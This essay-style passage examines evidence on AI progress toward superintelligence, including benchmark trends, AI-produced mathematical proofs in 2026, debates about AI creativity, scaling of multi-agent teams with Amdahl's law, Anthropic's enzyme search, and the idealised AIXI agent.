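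That is a reasonable way to compare tests, but the curve flattens on the ordinary axis because every further 10 points takes ten times as much effective compute, and this is true whichever axis one uses. Progress can remain steady as long as chips and software together keep multiplying effective compute at the same pace, and it would slow if that pace slowed. Neither graph shows when such a slowdown will come, or how much more a system can do with another 10 points.

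### Whether the gains are general

METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to broader work. Anthropic's models now do so well on many benchmarks that further improvement is hard to measure with them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

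One broader measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a base model predicts text. Kaplan published a graph of the loss of Anthropic's models falling over time, and OpenAI had earlier published a similar one for its own models. Predicting many kinds of text requires many kinds of knowledge, so a lower loss is some evidence of general improvement. But it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, including much of their skill at solving scientific problems and writing code.

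Another approach is to test models on tasks unlike those they were trained on. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a player into unfamiliar environments, similar to simple video games, without explaining the rules or the goal. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1 percent.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model was the same in both, so the difference of about 30 points came from better surrounding software rather than greater intelligence. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the software let the model use abilities it already had.

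The rise from under 1 percent to 70.3 percent on the standard setup is harder to explain this way. It probably includes a real gain in learning unfamiliar rules, although developers may also have trained their models on similar games once they knew what the test was like. To find out whether the rise is a gain in quality, someone would have to give the March models many more attempts, or the same adapted setup, and see whether they caught up.

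This weakness largely disappeared in eight months, so other current weaknesses may not be permanent either. But every environment in ARC-AGI-3 has a definite goal, so a program can check immediately whether the player has reached it. A researcher who chooses a new direction may have to wait months or years to learn whether it was a good one.

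## Whether AI has formed new ideas: the mathematics of 2026 and models trained on old texts

Mathematics offers some of the best evidence on whether AI can form new ideas or only apply existing ones faster, because AI solved several of the field's most famous problems in 2026 and mathematicians can inspect the solutions.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an established way of thinking, as when a composer writes another fugue. Transformational creativity changes the way of thinking itself, allowing ideas that the old rules excluded.

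For about two thousand years geometers assumed, as Euclid had, that exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line. In the nineteenth century a few of them dropped this assumption and found consistent geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees, which nobody could have found by proving more theorems from Euclid's assumptions.

Transformational creativity is an attractive sign of superintelligence because changing the rules seems to require something other than speed. A faster machine can try more combinations and explore further, so success at combining or exploring ideas may show only a gain in speed.

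This test has problems, though. People have changed the rules many times, so an AI that did so would only have matched them. The boundary also depends on how we describe the old way of thinking. Non-Euclidean geometry breaks Euclid's rules but obeys ordinary logic, so we could call it an exploration of all consistent geometries. Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check, accepts any concept a user can define precisely. Every proof in Lean therefore belongs to one enormous field that a machine could in principle explore. A more useful question is whether anyone could have reached the idea in a practical amount of time from what they already knew.

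### Number theory in a geometry problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. If the unit is √65 times the grid's spacing, every point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours one unit away, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², and each sum gives eight directions. Larger grids can use numbers with more such sums, so the average number of neighbours per point keeps growing, though very slowly. Erdős conjectured that in every arrangement this average grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.01.

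An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. A grid's arithmetic comes from the number system made by adding √−1 to the whole numbers. The model's construction uses much larger number systems, which allow many more neighbours, and converts them into points in the plane. Number theorists had developed the main tools for building such systems by the 1960s.

Mathematicians had therefore had the ingredients for about sixty years without combining them. But most experts believed the conjecture and may not have looked hard for a counterexample. In Boden's terms the result is mainly a combination, though of two fields that few people would have thought to connect. Massive search doesn't seem to explain the result, since a general-purpose reasoning model produced it without a special system for trying out proofs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the unit distance problem as an example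 of AI's significant autonomous contributions to mathematics.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never flattens anything, so anyone who knows roughly where the input was can recover it from the output. According to the conjecture, the output alone is then enough to recover the input.

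In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the football World Cup final on July 19. The counterexample is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it independently with another proof-checking system in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits a person, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

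The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, why a blind search would have been unlikely to find the counterexample. For a map this complicated, the determinant could contain about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. The map's three formulas have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total, so there are far more conditions to meet than numbers to adjust.

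Mathematicians later found a simpler way to see why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, such as (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Any of these three factors could have been the linear one, so three different inputs give the same output. But someone who knows that the linear factor was close to x − 1 can identify it and recover the input, even after a small change to the cubic.

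To get a counterexample, one also has to show that a suitable collection of such pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. The equivalence holds when the two factors never share a root and the cubics they can produce are restricted in the right way. Tao proves this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

The ingredients are much older than the solution. Fable contributed a particular map, so this was exploratory creativity, and people later supplied the clearer explanation. It may still have been a gain in quality, because Tao's count suggests that just trying more maps would not have worked. The count doesn't show how Fable found the map or whether it used anything like the later explanation.

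### The Riemann hypothesis

On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had not proved the three-dimensional case until 2025. These consequences make the theorem important, but the proof of an important theorem can rely on familiar ideas.

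Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. If true, it would limit as tightly as possible the error in estimates of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. In August 2026 Claude failed to prove it but found a weaker result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 other copies of itself to vet its approaches. Anthropic described the result as extending mathematicians' existing ideas. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to prove the hypothesis itself with those methods.

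The November proof took a different route. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the proof, whose timeline runs from October 6 to November 16 and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced. One company's AI-assisted work therefore built on another's.

Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a simpler version of the problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a point where it is zero five times over as five. If one can build such a polynomial that is zero five times over at every point one wants to count, there are at most 20 points. Mathematicians use derivatives to find how many times over a polynomial is zero at a point, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method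 did not carry over directly to ordinary primes.

Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to a suitable version of the full problem. Claude then suggested using a long chain of "theta lifts", an established construction in number theory, in place of the missing repeated zeros. Each lift stands in for one repetition. For primes up to X, the chain has √X lifts, or a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

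By this account, the proof combines an old strategy, an established construction and some ideas from the preceding weeks. Claude's long chain is the best candidate in these results for a new concept, because it supplied something mathematicians had lacked when they tried to use Stepanov's method on ordinary primes. Mathematicians might regard it as a new way of thinking if it also helps with other problems.

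Mathematicians will first have to understand the proof, which consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that four separate machine checks found no errors. His 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, still reduces the proof to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of a version in ordinary mathematical prose as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge thinks most of the proof is probably unnecessary, and a shortened Lean proof appeared within a week.

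Much of the length may therefore come from haste rather than depth. A 60,000-page argument is manageable for a mind with more speed and memory than a person has, even if a person could follow every step. If mathematicians cut the proof to a few hundred pages, it will look more like something they could have found themselves. One mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had spent more than a decade on a separate approach, though he says his 940-page manuscript has many problems and is far from ready.

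A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AI's earlier successes might have been on famous problems that happened to be easy for it, whereas people had named this one in advance as a warning sign. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move in AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol that surprised professional Go players. The comparison fits the surprise, but Move 37 was a new move under Go's existing rules.

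### How many problems, and how much search

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked beyond individual successes by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 fell in six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than fell between 1992 and 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

The analysis also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A machine might find a counterexample by trying a great many candidates, since each is often quick to check, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The Jacobian and unit distance counterexamples are therefore not typical of AI's results.

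Counts of this kind can mislead when the problems are obscure. Over the 20 months to August 2025, a website devoted to Erdős's questions changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that people had solved some of them years earlier without the site recording it. A solution is much less likely to go unrecorded for the hundred problems that mathematicians discuss most.

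The amount of search behind the results varies. For ten results that OpenAI announced in August, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is far less than the salaries of mathematicians who might work on such problems for years. But the figure excludes whatever OpenAI spent on problems that the model failed to solve.

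Some mathematicians think the number of solved problems is the wrong measure. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts that fully or partly solve 372 open problems. They argue that a proof becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and generalised it, and that a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the attention this requires. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes his second-best theorem as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminary definitions are right. A count of theorems would miss the achievement in such a case, which is finding the right definitions.

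These objections don't make the solutions less correct or less difficult to find. They do suggest that solving a famous problem is weaker evidence of transformational creativity than introducing a concept that mathematicians adopt because it makes many other problems easier. Six months is too short to see much of this.

### The abstraction barrier

One reason to doubt that AI will form new concepts is that it learns existing ones from human writing. People formed the concept of energy over centuries of experience with falling weights, engines and heat, but a language model learns the finished concept from text. Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible "abstraction barrier". Models trained on human concepts might exceed people only in speed and memory, because they would rearrange those concepts without forming new ones from the world itself. Deutsch thinks that no mind, however it learns,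 could exceed ours except in speed and memory.

Even then, speed would matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford the kind of effort that now produces a major mathematical result. They call this prospect "cognitive industrialization", and it requires no further breakthrough in the best models' abilities.

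The barrier is less convincing as a permanent limit. Every human mathematician also begins with other people's concepts, and some build new ones from them. Negative numbers, for example, can be defined precisely in terms of ordinary whole numbers, but they allow calculations that whole numbers alone do not.

AI can also learn from sources other than people, as AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess ideas showed. A language model working with a proof checker could keep a definition that helps it prove theorems even if no person had thought of it. The barrier to new ideas may be more serious in fields with few such outside checks, especially if new concepts there have to come from unfamiliar observations.

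The results of 2026 don't settle whether AI can form new concepts. Supporters of the barrier can point out that the unit distance and Jacobian arguments use existing human concepts throughout. But nearly every proof by a person does too, so the AI's reliance on them could mean either that it can't form new concepts or that it rarely needs to.

### Zahavy's missing jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a more specific argument about physics. The argument uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three types, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans.

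| Type of reasoning | What one starts with | What one concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans are from the bag, and they are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans are from the bag |

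Abduction means guessing at an explanation, which may be wrong. Zahavy also uses the word for inventing a new rule to explain something surprising. He argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that their structure prevents them from making the abductive "jump" to new axioms.

His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1907 Newton's theory of gravity fitted every known observation except a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce. It might have added a planet to Newton's theory, whereas Einstein replaced the theory's account of space and time.

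Einstein's starting point for general relativity was the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. Zahavy thinks that Einstein reached it by imagining physical sensations, and that language models have nothing comparable to ground their symbols in. But between 1913 and 1915 Einstein was mostly looking for equations that satisfied his principles, and he lost two years because he and Marcel Grossmann had wrongly rejected equations very close to the right ones. Zahavy considers it plausible that a modern model, given the same principles, could derive the theory and find the mistake.

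Zahavy's own account weakens his argument about prediction errors. Einstein was responding to a conflict between Newton's theory, in which gravity acted across a distance, and electromagnetism, which worked through fields. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find contradictions of this kind in the scientific literature. Texts of the time also reported that the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on were equal to within one part in a billion, and Newton's theory gave no reason why they should be. A system that looked for unexplained coincidences could have noticed this without imagining someone falling.

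As Zahavy stresses, finding the right response to a clue is harder than finding the clue, and his case is stronger on this point. Einstein needed eight years to turn his idea into a finished theory, and for most of that time he had no experiment that could show whether he was getting closer. An AI trained on problems with checkable answers has had little practice at working without such feedback.

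The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only partial evidence against Zahavy, who could classify the whole achievement as deduction because a theorem follows from its axioms. But deduction describes the finished proof better than the search for it. Claude proposed the chain of theta lifts as a guess at something that would make the desired conclusion follow, which resembles abduction. It could then check whether the guess worked, which Einstein mostly could not do with his own guesses.

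Zahavy proposes supplying the missing grounding by giving AI "world models", which simulate how physical objects behave. If he is right, developers could add the ability that present language models lack, so his argument does not establish a limit on AI in general.

### Einstein's theory as a test

To test whether AI can form new ideas, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed training one only on what people knew up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The AI could not simply repeat the theory, because its training data would not contain it.

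An AI with a 1911 cutoff could read about the jump that Zahavy thinks it can't make, because Einstein published the equivalence of acceleration and gravity in 1907 and had used it by 1911 to predict that gravity bends light. The remaining work was largely finding the right equations, which Zahavy thinks AI could plausibly do. Testing the jump itself would require a cutoff before 1907.

The instructions could also give too much away. An AI asked for a theory of gravity in which all observers are equal would already have Einstein's question, and choosing that question was part of his achievement. If the AI made a million attempts, someone would have to pick out the right theory without using later knowledge. Mercury's orbit could help, because general relativity predicts the observed shift in it, but Vulcan, a hypothetical planet, could also explain the shift if it were suitably placed.

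Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A model that passed this test would have formed an idea that was new only in the first sense. Passing would still be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, because the model would have formed a concept as original as one of the greatest in physics. But a person had already formed that concept, so passing would not show that AI can form concepts beyond human reach. Failure would show little about AI in general, because almost no physicist alive in 1907 would have passed either.

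### Models trained on old texts

Developers have begun to build the kind of model that such a test requires. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie in 2026, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on about 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a model of the same design on modern web text for comparison. Talkie can't be used for the Einstein test, because general relativity had already been famous for more than a decade by 1930.

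Talkie's developers showed it a few example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it to write others. It did far worse than the modern model, and most of its correct answers were very short or made small changes to the examples. In one case, the example encoded a message by shifting each letter forward in the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It could not have memorised that answer from a book of 1930, and the change required some grasp of what it means to reverse a procedure, but it is still a very small step compared with a new theory of gravity.

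Talkie's failures are weak evidence about what a leading model could do with the same knowledge, since leading models are much larger and train on many trillions of tokens. Developers can't close this gap just by spending more, because only a limited amount of pre-1931 text survives. They can digitise more of it, but scanned pages contain errors that make them harder to learn from, and an earlier cutoff leaves even less text.

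Successes are doubtful because later ideas may have leaked into the training text. A library may record an old book's original date even though the scanned edition has a modern introduction or footnotes. Talkie's developers tried to filter out such material, but some information about the Second World War and its aftermath still got into the model. They also used a modern language model to help train Talkie to hold conversations, which could pass on modern ways of thinking. A few leaked facts about the war would hardly affect a test of programming, but one leaked paragraph about curved spacetime could ruin the Einstein test. An apparent rediscovery would be convincing only if the developers could search the training text and show that the idea wasn't there.

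## Large teams of human-level AIs

Even if AIs never had an idea that people couldn't have had, developers could run human-level AIs in enormous numbers and at high speed. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than before, and find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. They think the more important question is whether the supply of chips, energy and money can keep growing long enough.

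### The argument from numbers

Under Genewein and colleagues' standard, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Thirty thousand experts do 300,000 years of work in a decade. A million expert-level copies running at ten times human speed do 10 million years of work every year, so they could do the same 300,000 years of work in 11 days. Even if 97 percent of their work was wasted, they would need only a year.

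The copies may become affordable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because each year chips become 1.5 times as powerful per dollar, spending on them rises 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Another decade at this pace would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Developers could then run 10 billion copies for every AI they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive.

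Copies might also be easier to organise than people. A large company needs layers of managers because nobody can talk to thousands of employees, but an AI in charge of other AIs could in effect talk to all of them. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also expect the next great rise in intelligence to come from many interacting minds rather than one enormous mind.

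The arithmetic assumes that the copies are experts. An AGI is only about as capable as a typical person, and it isn't obvious that any number of typical people could match 30,000 experts. Developers could train copies in different specialties, but it isn't clear how much that would add.

### Whether a crowd can replace a better mind

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would reach a human insight no matter how much it was sped up, and a million dogs seem no more likely to reach one. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) similarly argues that extra AI agents mainly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing them up.

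A group can use a brilliant idea only if one of its members thinks of it and the others recognise it. If each member independently has a one in 100,000 chance of thinking of it, about ten members in a group of a million will. But copies with the same training don't think independently, and may all miss it.

If a program can check the team's ideas, only one member has to find the right one. The right idea is harder to recognise if the members have to vote. Suppose 101 members choose between two options, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing the better one. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each member's chance is 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time. Voting makes a team very reliable at judgements that its typical member gets right, but it also overrules the rare member who is right when most of the others are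 wrong.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each side had about a day per move. The World Team played whichever move got the most votes. Four young players published recommendations before each vote, and many others shared their analysis on a public forum, some of it from chess programs.

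Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Later analysis found that the team could still have drawn in the endgame.

The team played far better than its average member, who would have lost quickly to Kasparov. But the figure of 50,000 overstates how many people contributed to the team's strength, much of which came from the four analysts, other strong players and computers. Most voters only had to accept good advice. The game is therefore better evidence for the value of good organisation than for the value of large numbers. It suggests that a group can play better than any of its members would alone, since none of the four analysts was close to Kasparov's level.

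One game can't measure how much better the team played than its members would have alone, especially since Kasparov could read the team's public discussions. He was also only somewhat stronger than other leading grandmasters, so the game doesn't show how a crowd would do against a mind far outside the human range. Players like the four champions who tried AlphaZero's puzzles would probably have voted against many of AlphaZero's moves.

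### Divisible and sequential tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team used about the same total amount of computation as the single agent, so the results show the effect of dividing the work rather than using more computation. The table gives average success rates on two of the six sets of tasks.

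| Organisation | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Agents that work independently | About 55% | 17.0% |
| Agents with a coordinator | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Agents that discuss the task | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Agents with a coordinator and some discussion | 60.4% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among a team of agents, because they can search news reports and company filings in parallel. A single agent has to search them one after another and looks at too few.

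The Minecraft tasks are sequential. To build a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. In one team of three agents, the first looked up the recipe, the second checked the supplies and the third did the crafting, although only the third agent's work was necessary. Their messages to each other took computing that a single agent could have used for the task.

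*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains another drawback of dividing a sequence of steps among agents. Each agent passes on only a summary of its work, so the next has to reconstruct the rest, and errors in one reconstruction make the next one worse. The paper therefore recommends a handoff only when it brings in new observations or abilities.

The effects were smaller on the other tasks. The best kind of team did 9 percent better than a single agent at web research, but every kind did 2 to 15 percent worse at software engineering. Teams generally did worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time.

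These figures may be out of date, because the study's newest models were from the GPT-5 generation. Mollick (2026) had expected that people would have to design AI teams as carefully as companies, but now finds, in *The Dot and the Swarm*, that newer models can learn to organise the work themselves. Better organisation should reduce wasted effort, but little of a strictly sequential task can be divided among a team.

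The number of AI workers seems to matter less than how capable each one is. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested one, three and five workers on 51 computer tasks. All three set-ups solved the same 18 tasks. The single worker also solved three that both teams missed, and each team solved two that the single worker missed. Adding workers mainly saved time, and the model behind them limited what they could do.

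A team may still succeed at a large project where a single agent fails. The software company Cursor thinks that single agents drift on long tasks because they have to remember both the overall plan and the details of the current step. Cursor's teams assign planning and coding to different agents, so no agent has to remember everything. In principle, though, one agent could do the same work by playing each role in turn and keeping separate notes for each, only much more slowly.

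### Less time at a higher total cost

Toby Ord's September 2026 essay *Swarm Scaling* (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*) examines this trade-off. Ord found that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time.

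Using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. Economists describe the same loss in human research with the exponent λ in Jones's growth equation, and Ord's figures correspond to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7. If n agents work n^λ times as fast as one, the total cost of a task is n^(1−λ) times as high. The table applies this to larger teams, assuming that λ stays the same as they grow.

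| Agents | Time if λ is 0.5 | Total cost if λ is 0.5 | Time if λ is 0.7 | Total cost if λ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1/10 | 10 | 1/25 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1/100 | 100 | 1/631 | 16 |

Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

Naam's much more pessimistic conclusion may be compatible with these figures. Ord's λ measures how much extra thinking a team can replace, while Naam asks how many harder problems the team can solve, and extra thinking also has diminishing returns. Suppose a model solves another 10 percentage points of a set of problems each time it thinks ten times as long. If λ is 0.5, a million agents can match one agent thinking a thousand times as long, so they would solve only 30 percentage points more than one agent.

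The introduction to Naam's essay mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people credit the solution to a large swarm of agents. Large teams can evidently contribute to major results, but we can't tell from this one whether a single agent with much more time would have failed.

### Amdahl's law and physical experiments

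For any particular job, the steps that must happen in sequence limit how much a team can help. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share F of the job divides perfectly among N workers and the rest doesn't divide at all, the workers finish it faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − F) + F/N)

Suppose a job takes one worker 1,000 days, and a tenth of it is a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before. A thousand copies of that worker can split the rest and finish it in less than a day, but the chain still takes 100 days, so they complete the job only about 10 times faster. One mind that thinks 1,000 times faster also speeds up the chain, and finishes the whole job in a day.

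Physical experiments limit the faster mind too, because cells grow at the same rate however quickly a scientist thinks. In the last column of the table, 50 of the 1,000 days are experiments that nobody can shorten, 100 are sequential reasoning and 850 are divisible work.

| Who does the job | No experiments | 50 days of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1,000 days | 1,000 days |
| 1,000 copies | 101 days | 151 days |
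| One mind 1,000 times faster | 1 day | 51 days |
| 1,000 copies of the faster mind | 2.4 hours | 50.1 days |

Even if experiments make up just a twentieth of the job, the faster AI finishes only about 20 times sooner, and running a thousand copies saves less than one more day.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds the effort lost to coordination to the formula. In an example where a fifth of the work is sequential and coordination wastes a fifth of the agents' effort, four agents work 2.2 times as fast as one, and 16 agents only 3.8 times as fast. The team can never work more than five times as fast as one agent, however many agents it has. If coordination wastes enough effort, a team is slower than a single agent.

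Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 agents, shows a similar shortfall in practice. Its developer, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that using the agents cuts the time for a task by a factor of up to 4.5. If coordination took no time, Amdahl's law would put the share of the work that must be done in sequence at about 21 percent, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell sequential work from poor coordination.

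Few jobs split neatly into a sequential part and a divisible part. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) instead simulates a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. With enough laboratories, many experiments can run in parallel, and only those that need earlier results have to wait.

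Clark quotes Google DeepMind researchers who expect the main limit on AI scientists to be physical resources and testing, not a shortage of promising ideas. AI can already do some of the laboratory work. On SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks in a mostly automated laboratory, Claude Fable 5.1 had a pass rate of 45.3 percent. Such systems could run more experiments at once and lose less time between them, but they can't speed up a reaction that takes a week.

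### Anthropic's enzyme search

Searching a large database is a nearly ideal job for a team because agents can examine different parts of it without waiting for one another. In work that Anthropic announced in September 2026, about 950 Claude agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the agents worked mostly on their own.

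The agents looked for systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) describes how one agent noticed a pattern of repeats just by looking at the DNA sequence. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, which scientists also first noticed as unusual repeats. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the human direction as only "high-level".

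The search took about 20,000 agent-hours. One agent working without a break would have needed about 2.3 years, so using a large team seems mainly to have made the search faster.

*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the discovery was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

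If Mestre is right about the similarity, people could make this discovery without a team of 950 agents, whether or not their work influenced Claude. The dispute over that influence matters more for judging how independently the agents worked. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Finding out will take laboratory experiments, which extra agents can't speed up nearly as much as they sped up the search.

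## The theoretical maximum of intelligence and the limits below it

A large team can achieve more without any member becoming more intelligent. How intelligent a single mind could become is a separate question. Computer scientists' theoretical answer is an idealised agent called AIXI, which Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, defined around 2000.

AIXI starts without knowing what kind of world it is in. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate, including that world's rule for giving rewards, and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. After each observation, it reduces the weight of worlds in which that observation was unlikely and drops those in which it was impossible. It then calculates the reward each possible plan would bring in each remaining world and takes the first step of the plan with the highest weighted average reward.

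Suppose AIXI has seen the digits 0101010101. A program that prints "01" forever is short, while one that switches to ones after the tenth digit needs extra instructions. AIXI therefore expects a 0 next but still gives some probability to a 1. It also explores without a separate instruction to do so, because when it calculates the value of opening an unfamiliar door, it includes the benefit of anything useful it might find.

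### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg, another co-author of the DeepMind report, and Hutter used the same ingredients to define the intelligence of any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the score of the agent π, and μ is a possible world, including its rewards. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that world. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Σ means adding up the results for all computable worlds. A world with a 12-bit program counts a quarter as much as one with a 10-bit program.

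No agent can score higher than AIXI, because AIXI chooses its actions to maximise this sum. It can still do worse than another agent in a particular world. For example, there might be only two possible worlds, in each of which the agent may open one door, once. The reward is behind the left door in the 10-bit world and behind the right door in the 12-bit world. AIXI opens the left door, so it gets nothing in the 12-bit world, where an agent that always opens the right door would get the reward. But that agent's overall score is only a quarter of AIXI's. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a given set of tests, though AIXI eventually does better as the range of tasks widens, if both have learned from the same data.

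### Why nobody can build AIXI

Some programs that AIXI would have to consider run forever without producing anything, and no method can identify all of them in advance. Approximations avoid this problem by ignoring programs above a certain length and stopping the rest after a fixed number of steps. They come closer to AIXI as both limits rise.

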